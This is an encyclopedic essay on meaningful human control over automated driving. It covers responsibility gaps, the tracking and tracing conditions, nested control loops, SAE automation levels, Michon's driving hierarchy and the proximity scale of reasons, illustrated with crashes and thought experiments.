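# Control-loop models of meaningful human control in automated driving

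## What control of a self-driving car means

Meaningful human control is the idea that people can stay in control of an automated system, and answerable for what it does, without operating it themselves. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. From 2017 a group of philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands applied it to cars that do some or all of their own driving. Part of that work describes control as nested feedback loops. The innermost loops are fast and handle steering and braking. The loops around them are slower, and the outermost involve the designers, regulators and social norms that shape how such cars behave.

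A recent crash illustrates the difficulty with the word "control". On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, who was alone in the car, had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's software for steering, braking and accelerating under a driver's supervision. He told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), however, the car's data showed that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph, against a speed limit of 30 mph, when it crashed.

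The man with his foot on the pedal is the obvious candidate for who controlled the car, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The victim's family sued both him and Tesla, alleging a defective design, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). Both may turn out to be partly responsible. In 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a different fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay more than $200 million, according to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025). If the driver in Katy really was unconscious, his foot moved the car much as a brick on the pedal would have, and we would have to look for a person in control at an earlier time or further from the driver's seat.

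### From weapons to cars

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to the campaign group Article 36, which used it in 2013. The group demanded that people, not computers, keep control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Critics of autonomous weapons at the time doubted that a machine could tell a combatant from a civilian, thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and feared that there would be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime. The short phrase covered all three objections, which helps explain why so many governments and scholars adopted it.

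The phrase "meaningful human control" was also vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and so could not derive rules or design guidelines from it. They set out to supply such a theory, and began by ruling out some easy answers. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present and is a cause of what follows, but has no meaningful control. Neither does someone who can intervene but badly misjudges what the machine can do. Naming a responsible person in law does not help much either, since criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a court will struggle to convict someone who had none of these.

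Behind these arguments lies the worry about a responsibility gap: a harmful outcome for which nobody can fairly hold any person responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 with learning machines in mind. Blame normally presupposes that someone could have predicted and controlled what happened, and a machine that changes its behaviour by learning makes both harder. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, use a broader classification with four kinds of gap:

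- in culpability, where nobody is to blame;
- in moral accountability, where the people involved cannot understand or explain what their system did;
- in public accountability, where officials cannot explain it to those they answer to;
- in active responsibility, where people are unable to meet their obligations in the first place.

The last of these gaps is important for cars because it can exist before any accident. A driver who is supposed to monitor the software but cannot in practice keep watching is already in this gap. Some philosophers deny that AI creates responsibility gaps at all, or that the gaps are new. But the case for designing against them depends little on whether they are new, because older causes, such as the large number of people involved in a complex system, are also present in driving.

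Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended their account from weapons to cars at the end of their paper, arguing that transport accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. The Delft project on automated driving ran from 2017 to 2021. Its core assumption was that people and institutions should remain ultimately in control of driving in mixed traffic, "though not necessarily directly", a qualification central to the theory.

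### Tracking and tracing

The theory borrows from the debate on free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The mental process behind the action must respond reasonably well to reasons, which an agoraphobic's does not if the phobia keeps them indoors while someone outside needs rescuing. The process must also be the person's own, rather than the result of brainwashing or manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that when people act through an automated system, the system is part of the process that leads to the action, so both requirements apply to the whole process, including the system.

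The first requirement becomes the tracking condition. A system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. "System" here includes the people in it. The counterfactual test, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity.

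Good results are therefore not enough. One image classifier learned to separate photographs of wolves and huskies, apparently without error, by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that braked for pedestrians only at painted crossings would have a similar defect, which might go unnoticed for a long time. The car must also identify what is around it correctly, since it cannot respond to a reason to avoid hitting a cyclist if its sensors classify the cyclist as a shadow.

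The condition does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest the traffic rules that public authorities set and some of the unwritten conventions among road users, but possibly not an individual driver's own interpretation of either. They also accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. Changing the road can also improve control, since a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the condition on a road that keeps them out of its way.

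The second requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from how philosophers treat drunk driving. They hold a driver who is too drunk to control the car responsible for a crash because responsibility traces back to the earlier, sober decision to drink. With automated systems, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the driver, such as a designer or a maintenance engineer.

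The requirement that one person have both kinds of understanding is strict, because it isn't enough for different people to have one each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Each group has only one kind of understanding, which leaves a responsibility gap. A similar gap could arise with a self-driving car, with its software engineers in the place of the programmers and its owner in the place of the commanders.

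The tracking and tracing conditions lead to more useful questions about the crash in Katy. For tracking, the question is whether a car should carry out a full-throttle command on a 30 mph street when traffic law and the residents' safety were both strong reasons against it. For tracing, the question is whether the driver, or anyone at the company, was in a position to understand what the software and pedal could do in combination. The preliminary findings establish what the pedal did but don't answer either question.

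### What engineers mean by control

Control engineers use the word "control" more narrowly, and cruise control illustrates their vocabulary. The driver chooses a target, say 100 km/h, and a sensor measures the actual speed. A controller, here a small piece of software, subtracts the measured speed from the target and calculates how far to open the throttle. The throttle is the actuator, the part that acts on the car. The sensor then measures the new speed and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop, or closed loop, because the result of each correction feeds into the next one. An open loop has no feedback, so a throttle fixed in one position would stay there whatever the car's speed.

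The difference appears when something disturbs the car. Suppose that the throttle setting for 100 km/h on the flat yields only 80 km/h on a certain hill. With the brick, the car slows to 80. Now suppose that for every km/h of shortfall the controller adds enough throttle to raise the final speed by 4 km/h. The car settles at the speed *v* for which

*v* = 80 + 4 × (100 − *v*),

which gives *v* = 96. The loop has reduced an error of 20 km/h to 4, and it has done so without any measurement of the hill. A stronger correction would shrink the error further, but delay limits how strong it can be. If the speed reading arrives late, or the engine responds slowly, the controller goes on adding throttle after the car has recovered. The speed overshoots, the next correction is too large in the other direction, and with enough delay the swings grow instead of dying away.

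Engineers usually draw a control loop as a block diagram, with boxes for components and arrows for signals, so that anyone can see whether the loop closes. For cruise control, one arrow carries the speed error to the controller, another carries the throttle command to the car, and a third carries the car's speed through the sensor and back to be compared with the set speed.

Loops can also be nested, one inside another. In adaptive cruise control, for example, an outer loop can compare the gap to the car ahead with the desired gap and set the target speed for an inner loop to follow.

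Engineers also use "tracking" to mean keeping a measured quantity close to its target. "Set-point following" is a safer name for this, because it has little to do with the tracking condition. For example, conventional cruise control will hold 100 km/h very accurately even when the car is about to hit a stationary lorry. It follows its set point but does not respond at all to a compelling reason for slowing down.

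### Who does what at each level of automation

The engineering association SAE International maintains the usual scale, from 0 to 5, for describing how driving is divided between driver and machine. The table follows its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). "Fallback" means dealing with a failure, or with conditions the system cannot handle.

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who monitors the road and responds | Who is the fallback |
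|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over on request |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

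Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2 because its driver has to watch the road throughout. Conventional cruise control is Level 0 because it does not respond to other vehicles or road signs. Levels 4 and 5 look identical in the table but differ in their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. A system's domain might be limited to slow motorway traffic in fair weather, for example, and only Level 5 has no such limit. SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, but much of the discussion of human control needs a wider sense that covers any hardware and software that does some or all of the driving.

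The levels describe what a manufacturer intends each party to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Someone who falls asleep at Level 3 is still defined as the person ready to take over, so a vehicle's level cannot establish that anyone has meaningful control. SAE International strongly discourages saying that a driver or a system "has control", because the word's legal meanings can have little to do with engineering control loops.

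Yet the same document also uses loops to describe driving. It includes a schematic of the driving task, labelled "not a control diagram", and explains that Level 2 automates the innermost loop and Levels 3 to 5 automate both inner loops, but not trip planning. The scheme draws on the psychologist John Michon's division of driving into strategic, tactical and operational levels. The Delft researchers extend the scheme outwards with a "proximity scale" that orders human reasons by how closely they bear on a car's behaviour.

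The engineering picture may not extend this far. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call meaningful human control "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory", and they base it mainly on the fit between a system's behaviour and people's reasons, with less weight on direct causal influence. A controller can easily calculate the difference between two speeds, but nobody has an equally simple way to calculate the difference between what a car did and what a society had reason to want. Can human control over such a car still consist of nested control loops, and what would that description add?

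## The three levels of driving as nested feedback loops

Nested loops are easiest to justify for driving itself, which psychologists had divided into levels long before much of it could be automated. John Michon of the University of Groningen set out the best-known division, into three levels, in 1985. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces it to his inaugural lecture of 1971 and finds much the same levels in a 1982 publication by Donges, who named them navigation, guidance and stabilisation.

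At the strategic level, drivers plan a journey. Kuiken and Heijer (1995), in *Driver support systems and traffic safety*, include both the route and the general way of driving on that trip in this planning. The way of driving depends on the driver's goals and on what they know about the traffic and their own condition. At the tactical level, drivers respond to the road and other traffic by overtaking, turning or stopping. At the operational level, they carry out these manoeuvres with the steering wheel and pedals. The time spans in the table follow *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020), and the last two columns show how the levels would connect if they formed nested loops.

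| Level | What the driver decides | Time span | What passes down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Destination, route, general way of driving | Minutes to hours | The next exit or turn, and how much of a hurry to be in | Progress of the trip |
| Tactical | Lane changes, turns, stops | Seconds | A path and a target speed | Whether the manoeuvre worked |
| Operational | Steering, braking, accelerating | Hundreds of milliseconds | Movements of the wheel and pedals | The car's position and speed |

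Researchers still use Michon's levels. For example, *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses them to sort theories of how drivers multitask. Nested loops need levels that differ in speed, so not every hierarchy of driving would convert into them. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) instead proposes three levels that differ in complexity: sensorimotor, reasoning from the car's own point of view, and social.

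### What Michon drew and what others added

Michon's own diagram contains less feedback than the table. Criteria for route and speed pass down from the strategic level to the tactical, and criteria for feedback pass down from the tactical level to the operational. The two lower levels also receive input from the environment. In his text, Michon describes influence in the other direction, observing that drivers occasionally adapt their goals to the outcome of a manoeuvre. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) explains that Michon thought a comprehensive model should contain all three levels and control the flow of information between them. This was a requirement for future models, and he did not draw a feedback loop at each level himself.

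Michon was trying to get beyond feedback loops. In *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, Michon and Kuiken wrote in 1992 that the feedback models of the 1960s could predict lane keeping and car following fairly precisely under ideal conditions, but could not adapt. Some models added a switch that reset the controller when, say, a dry road turned icy. Michon and Kuiken pointed out that such a switch amounts to an if-then rule, and Michon preferred to base a model of the whole driving task on such rules.

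Others later interpreted Michon's hierarchy as nested feedback loops, which is a natural reading. The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* gives the general pattern for a layered controller, in which each layer receives commands from the layer above and observations (percepts) from the layer below. The vehicle architecture in *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* also has feedback loops at several levels.

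### Why the inner loop has to be faster

Engineers call this arrangement cascade control. They design the outer loop on the assumption that the inner loop will soon reach the target it is given. This is reasonable only if the inner loop is much faster than the outer one, a condition called separation of time scales.

Take a car that is one metre to the left of the centre of its lane. An outer loop measures this offset, *y*, and sets a target for the car's sideways speed: 0.5 m/s towards the centre for every metre of offset. An inner loop turns the steering wheel to produce that speed. If the inner loop were instantaneous, the offset would shrink smoothly, with a time constant *T* of 2 seconds. In reality the sideways speed lags behind its target by some characteristic time *τ*. Writing *y*′ for the sideways speed and *y*″ for its rate of change, we get

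*τy*″ = −*y*/*T* − *y*′.

This is also the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. The car returns to the centre without crossing it only if *T* is at least four times *τ*. A *τ* of 0.2 seconds easily meets this condition. At 2 seconds, the inner loop is no faster than the outer one, and the car overshoots the centre by 16 cm. At 8 seconds, it overshoots by 44 cm and keeps weaving for most of a minute, because the outer loop keeps issuing corrections before the earlier ones have taken effect.

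A pure delay, where the car carries out every command exactly but late, is worse. If the delay were more than about 3.1 seconds, each swing would be larger than the last.

A fast inner loop also deals with small disturbances, such as gusts of wind, before the outer loop needs to respond to them. The separation can also fail when the outer loop is too fast. A navigation system that switched between two exits every few seconds would make the car start and abandon lane changes, even if the steering worked perfectly. Designers of automated vehicles normally run the levels on different time scales. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022), which drafts an architecture for such a vehicle, describes running time as a significant difference between the levels in earlier designs.

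### Leaving a motorway by an off-ramp

Suppose a driver is heading home at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the left-hand lane of a motorway, in a country that drives on the right. Before setting off, the driver planned which exit to take, but not how to steer.

Two kilometres, or 67 seconds, before the exit, the plan becomes a tactical matter because the car has to be in the right-hand lane. The driver finds a gap and changes lane, moving 3.5 m sideways and 150 m forwards in 5 seconds. At the exit, the driver moves into the deceleration lane and slows to 15 m/s for the bend in the ramp. If that lane is 225 m long, the driver can slow down in 10 seconds by braking steadily at 1.5 m/s². The tactical level has now given the operational level a path and a speed for each point along it.

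Suppose a gust turns the car half a degree off course before it reaches the exit. At 30 m/s, the car drifts sideways at 0.26 m/s. A steering correction after 0.3 seconds stops the drift at about 8 cm. If corrections came only every 5 seconds, the time a lane change takes, the drift would reach 1.3 m. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it would cross the line after just over 3 seconds.

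Human drivers don't correct every error immediately. Kuiken and Heijer note that even operational driving is too complex to be purely closed-loop, and that drivers can steer for a while by predicting what the car and the road will do. This lets them glance over their shoulder before changing lanes. The lowest loop is briefly open during the glance, which is safe as long as the prediction is correct.

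Information has to travel upwards as well. If a line of lorries fills the right-hand lane, the driver waits for another gap. If there is still no safe gap 300 m before the exit, which is 10 seconds away, the manoeuvre has failed. Better steering cannot fix this, so the driver has to change the plan, perhaps by going on to the next exit, say 8 km and four and a half minutes further on. If instructions only travelled down the hierarchy and no information came back up, the instruction to leave at the first exit would stand however dangerous it had become.

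### Four loops at once

In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (2003), Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau explicitly described driving as four loops that run simultaneously. Their model came from a project at Saab, and Hollnagel's later Extended Control Model uses the same four loops. They objected to Michon's remark that a comprehensive model needs a structure that "enables control to switch from one level to the other", which they took to imply that control is on only one level at a time, whereas a driver can hold a lane, overtake and monitor the fuel gauge at the same time.

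That reading of Michon may be harsh, since it could be the driver's attention that switches. According to *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015), after extensive practice the lower level of a skill can run without help from the higher one, until the surroundings become unpredictable and the task needs attention again.

Hollnagel and colleagues use "tracking" to mean set-point following. In this lowest loop, the driver holds speed, distance and position in cycles of less than a second, without paying attention to the task. The next loop, regulating, sets the targets for tracking, such as a speed or a position relative to other cars, and lasts between a second and a minute. The third loop, monitoring, covers the state of the car, the road signs and the hazards around it, and can last for the whole journey. The outermost loop, targeting, sets the destination and the criteria for driving.

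The outermost loop does not quite fit the pattern of feedback getting slower with each loop outward. Choosing a destination takes minutes, less time than monitoring does, and is slow only in that it happens rarely, mostly before the trip. Hollnagel and colleagues describe it as "distinctly an open-loop activity", because drivers judge their progress towards a goal by rough estimates, or by a sudden uneasy feeling about where they are. If feedback is already this loose for the driver's own destination, we should not assume that it becomes tighter in loops further out.

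The model is most useful for showing how a disturbance at one level affects the others. A driver who learns on the motorway that they are late may accept a smaller gap between lorries when changing lanes. In the other direction, a safety system that brakes suddenly can disrupt the lane change and, if the disturbance is large enough, the driver's monitoring of everything else. A model that places control on only one level at a time would have difficulty representing either effect.

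Because Hollnagel and colleagues treat the driver and car as a single unit, their model does not settle how the two should divide the work. In *Driver–vehicle cooperation*, Guo, Sentouh and colleagues (2019) propose an architecture for dividing it. They start from the layered designs of existing automated driving systems and adapt the functions so that driver and automation can control the car jointly in different ways. They argue that this is possible because planning and control in robotics correspond to concepts that ergonomists use for human thought and action. If the correspondence holds, a driver can work with the automation at one level and leave another to it. On the way to the exit, the driver might choose the gap and let the automation steer into it, or both might apply force to the steering wheel at the same time.

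### Which levels pass to the machine

*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) combines Michon's levels with SAE International's levels of driving automation. The user handles the strategic level at every SAE level, and the table shows who handles the other two.

| SAE level | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | User | Driver, at least officially | System, under the driver's supervision |
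| 3 | User | System, until it asks the driver to take over | System, until it asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | User, within the operational design domain | System | System |

The tactical entry for Level 2 is qualified because a driver can have a duty at that level without making any of the choices there. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for example, changes lanes and takes exits by itself, but its driver has to watch the road. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) suggests that a partially automated car can take over both lower levels and leave the driver with the strategic one.

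Automation may not take over even a single task completely. Monkhouse points out that adaptive cruise control still shares control of speed with the driver, who can override it at any time and may have to step in when another vehicle cuts in front. The system also does not stop a driver from leaving it on while approaching a roundabout.

At Level 3, the system takes over both lower loops, and both can return to the driver at the same time. Fernández Llorca describes this as a reversal in which the driver assists the system. If the system's operational design domain covers only the motorway, the driver has to take over at the off-ramp. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m during ten seconds' notice, and some drivers may need longer.

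A Level 4 system that reaches the limit of its operational design domain has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder. The user still chooses where to go. Fernández Llorca uses this to answer an old quip that a truly autonomous car, told to drive to work, would go to the beach instead. He argues that it would never do so, because even software that selects routes and destinations does it for purposes that the user has defined. He is right about that, but the operational design domain still limits the user's choice. If the office is outside it, a Level 4 car cannot take the user there, so the limits of the lower levels of driving also restrict the strategic level.

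### Is control in Michon's sense too easy to have?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use Michon's hierarchy to define control. An agent controls a system to the extent that the system responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. A passenger who asks a driverless taxi for the station and gets there counts as in control, because the taxi followed the passenger's plan. Yet the passenger may have no idea how the taxi chooses its speed or judges a gap, and no way to affect either. They describe such passengers as holding "very loose reins", and worry that designers would mistake this for adequate control.

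They also object that the definition treats human and machine controllers alike. Software has operational control of a car as long as the car does what the software commands. But only people can be responsible for a crash, so treating the two alike can leave a responsibility gap.

Their example of a fatal crash in 2016 shows how little the definition requires. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have slowed if he had braked, and it was taking him where he wanted to go, so he arguably still had control at two of Michon's levels. But the car did not respond to his obvious wish to arrive without hitting anything.

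The first objection is not quite fair to Michon himself. In *Traffic and Safety*, he asks how to describe the various aspects of the driving task in a coherent model. The drivers he was describing in 1985 performed all three tasks, so he did not need to decide whether one would be enough for control. The "or" in the definition comes from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who concede that it is unclear how far the three levels correspond to a general notion of control. The definition could just as well use "and". Hollnagel and colleagues similarly require effective control on all levels at the same time, a test that a taxi passenger on their own would clearly fail.

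The second objection still holds after this change. The requirement applies to the driver and car together, so a car that handled every level well while its occupant slept could meet it. The same objection applies to Michon's own work. Michon and Kuiken rank nine kinds of driver support by how much control the machine has, from making things easier to see up to "robot driving". They use the word "control" for machines without asking who would be responsible. This mattered little in their project, because their electronic co-driver would mostly warn and advise a person who was still driving.

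Michon did not use his description of driving tasks as a theory of responsible control, but later users of the three levels are tempted to, and the objection is fair against that use. Fernández Llorca labels one end of his chart of automation levels as the driver's responsibility and the other as the system's. He concludes that the people in a Level 4 or 5 car bear no responsibility for the driving. That may well be correct, but assigning responsibility to "the system" does not identify who is responsible.

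Michon's hierarchy also stops at the driver's plan. In the motorway example, the car steers right because the driver wants to take the exit to get home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add further reasons: the driver wants to go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Traffic law and the junction designer's intentions are also relevant to the turn, although they need not be part of any driver's plan.

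## The scale from immediate intentions to social norms

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a proximity scale, which orders human reasons of every kind by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The intention to steer right is near one end, and the values of a whole society are at the other. The tracking condition does not specify which reasons and which people are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio feared that designers who had to interpret "relevant" for themselves would make arbitrary and morally problematic choices. They offered the scale as a common framework for identifying and prioritising the potentially relevant reasons and people.

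### From a water pump to a theory of plans

The scale draws on the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, started from three forms of intention. A driver can intend to visit a friend next week, signal with the intention of turning, and turn the wheel intentionally. Her main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people inside. For Anscombe these are four descriptions of one action, in a fixed order, because each later one gives the intention behind the one before.

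Asking "Why?" repeatedly leads from the arm to the poisoning. Thompson (1998) points out in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that the man's own reasoning runs in the opposite direction, from the end to the means. Driving has the same two-way order. The driver reasons from a plan down to pressing a pedal, and asking why the driver pressed it leads back up to the plan. But Anscombe was describing how reasons explain an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she denied that carrying out an intention is a causal relation between the intention and the act. In a feedback loop, the target must have a causal effect on the controller, so an ordering of reasons does not by itself describe a control system.

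Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s added plans to the philosophical account of intention. Alfred Mele, summarising it in 1992, called an intention to do something now "proximal" and an intention to do something later "distal". Distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which help people coordinate what they do over time and with each other. A distal intention influences behaviour, and a person who has one tends not to reconsider it and is under pressure to keep their other intentions consistent with it. For example, a driver who has decided to take an exit does not reconsider at every sign and cannot consistently plan to stay in the left-hand lane.

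Joseph Raz argued in 1975 that rules and norms are reasons too, and that they coordinate more immediate intentions much as plans do. He also thought that a norm can exclude some competing reasons altogether. A driver who accepts the rule about red lights does not weigh it against being late, because the rule excludes lateness as a reason to drive through. Norms differ in which reasons they exclude, so the same rule might still allow the driver to edge forward for an ambulance.

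The scale also draws on the "accordion effect", a term that Joel Feinberg coined and Donald Davidson made famous. We can describe what a driver does narrowly, as turning the wheel, or more broadly, as leaving the motorway or going home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the effect to show that many nested reasons can explain the same movement of a car. However, the effect also covers things a person does without having a reason to do them. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, lights up a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Cars also have effects that nobody intended, and the proximity scale does not include them.

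### Where the scale goes beyond Michon

On this scale, Michon's strategic tasks correspond to distal intentions, his operational tasks to proximal ones, and his tactical tasks fall in between. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see no conflict between Michon's three classes and Bratman's two, because they regard both as ways of dividing a continuous range. The table applies the scale to the motorway trip, from the most distal reasons to the most proximal.

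| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically holds it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Nobody should get hurt on the road | Society | None |
| Laws and other norms | Keep to the speed limit on the ramp | Government, regulators | None |
| Plans | Get home safely tonight | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
| Intended manoeuvres | Move into the right-hand lane | Driver | Tactical |
| Immediate intentions | Steer right now | Driver | Operational |

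The top two rows have no equivalent in Michon. They matter because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to identify who could be in control of a system as well as what it responds to. A company or a state can hold reasons, so it could share control of a car that none of its members is driving. Later work has revised the scale. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) places a single "moral" level above Michon's three, with respect for regulations as its example. Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Automated Vehicles*, add designers, policy-makers and law enforcement between society and the driver, and extend the scale to vehicles and roads.

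*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) provides some empirical support for linking kinds of reasons to kinds of people. It draws on interviews with experts about how automated vehicles should choose manoeuvres, and finds a relationship between the type of reason and how close the people concerned are to the vehicle. It also finds that several reasons can bear on a single manoeuvre. These findings support the scale as a description of how experts sort reasons, but they cannot establish which reasons a car should follow.

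A person can have a distal reason without having any of the proximal reasons that would carry it out. Someone who takes a train home, for example, has a plan but no intentions about the train's speed or braking. Designers can therefore choose whose reasons a vehicle responds to most. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that an automated system might respond to the distal reasons of people further up the chain of design and operation, or more to the driver's proximal reasons.

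### Time, complexity and a vehicle on Mars

The scale orders reasons by time and complexity. Proximal reasons are usually closer in time to the behaviour they explain. They are also simpler and explain it in more detail. For example, the plan to go home breaks down into taking certain roads, and taking a road breaks down into braking, steering and accelerating. The intention to brake does not normally break down any further.

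Only a reason's position relative to other reasons matters on this scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds perfectly, but about 14 minutes late, to someone on Earth who wants to steer it away from a crater. The delay puts even the most proximal intention far from the behaviour in time, but it applies equally to every reason. If one intention preceded the behaviour by a second and another by an hour, adding 14 minutes to both would not change their order.

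For a control engineer, the absolute delay is crucial. In the lane-keeping example, a pure delay of just over three seconds made each swing of the car larger than the last. The person steering the vehicle on Mars would see the crater 14 minutes late, and the command would take another 14 minutes to arrive. Even at 4 cm/s, the vehicle would travel 67 m in those 28 minutes. A steering loop that depended on the person's corrections would therefore fail on Mars, even though the order of the reasons would stay the same.

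The two measures can also rank intentions differently. The intention to brake at an exit in an hour's time is simpler than the intention to merge now between two lorries while leaving room for a motorcycle, but the second is closer in time, so it is unclear which is more proximal. Veluwenkamp (2022) observes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly. They call it two-dimensional, which would allow for such differences, but then place reasons along a single line. This is harmless when the scale only describes reasons, but becomes a problem when software has to use a reason's position to decide what to do.

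### Two rules, Lucy and John

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate that use with a simple algorithm for a highly automated car:

1. A reason passes if no more distal reason conflicts with it, and fails otherwise.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

In their first story, Lucy is driving home in dense fog. She distrusts technology and has left her car's autopilot off. The car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves around a wreck that she has not seen. She stops in a safe place to check on the scene. Her wish to drive herself satisfied the first rule because it didn't conflict with the law or with her other plans. It would have failed the rule if manual driving had been illegal. Her intention to keep going straight failed the rule once there was a wreck ahead, because it conflicted with her plan to get home safely.

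The rules eliminate the intention to drive straight on, but they do not produce the swerve by themselves. The remaining wish to drive manually and plan to get home do not specify a steering angle, so some other part of the car has to find a manoeuvre that serves the plan. The conflict also depends on the road, since driving straight on and getting home safely are compatible when the lane is clear.

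Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons suggests another description of Lucy's case. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Lucy had a motivating reason to drive straight on, based on her false belief that the lane was clear, but no normative reason to do so. Both kinds occur at every point on the scale, and Veluwenkamp argues that cars should respond to the normative ones. If so, Lucy's case involved no conflict between the relevant reasons, because only one of her two reasons was normative.

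However, a car that responded only to good reasons could be overbearing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, where the addict will gamble away a child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it's not obvious that the car should refuse.

In the second story, John reaches the same wreck after a late night at work, with the autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it. When the car starts to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects both, stops with its hazard lights on, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on a safety vest and offer his help. It overrides his intention to accelerate and his plan to go straight home because both conflict with a legal duty to rescue, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio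 place further out on the scale.

The two stories differ more than the algorithm makes it appear. The car overrides Lucy to serve her own plan, and she would probably welcome this, whereas it overrides John for the sake of other people, against a plan he still holds. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily advocating cars like John's, and that a different algorithm could give drivers more freedom by ranking some proximal reasons above distal ones.

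### A rule that outlives its purpose

Giving the more distal reason priority can also make a car less safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a wet two-lane road when a heavy branch falls 24 m ahead, blocking the outer part of its lane. If the car brakes immediately at 6 m/s², it will still hit the branch at 38 km/h. Moving 1.5 m sideways would clear the branch, so the driver steers towards the other lane, which is empty. This means crossing a solid centre line, which the road authority painted to protect a junction that closed years ago.

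The first rule excludes steering because steering would break the law against crossing solid lines. Braking is legal, so the second rule selects it, and the car hits the branch.

A defender of the algorithm could reply that protecting life is more distal than any traffic law, so the first rule should block the law as well. But the algorithm does not specify whether a blocked reason can still block others. If it can, the steering remains forbidden; otherwise, the car may cross the line, which seems right here. But then any value could cancel any law that conflicts with it, so freedom of movement, for instance, could cancel a speed limit.

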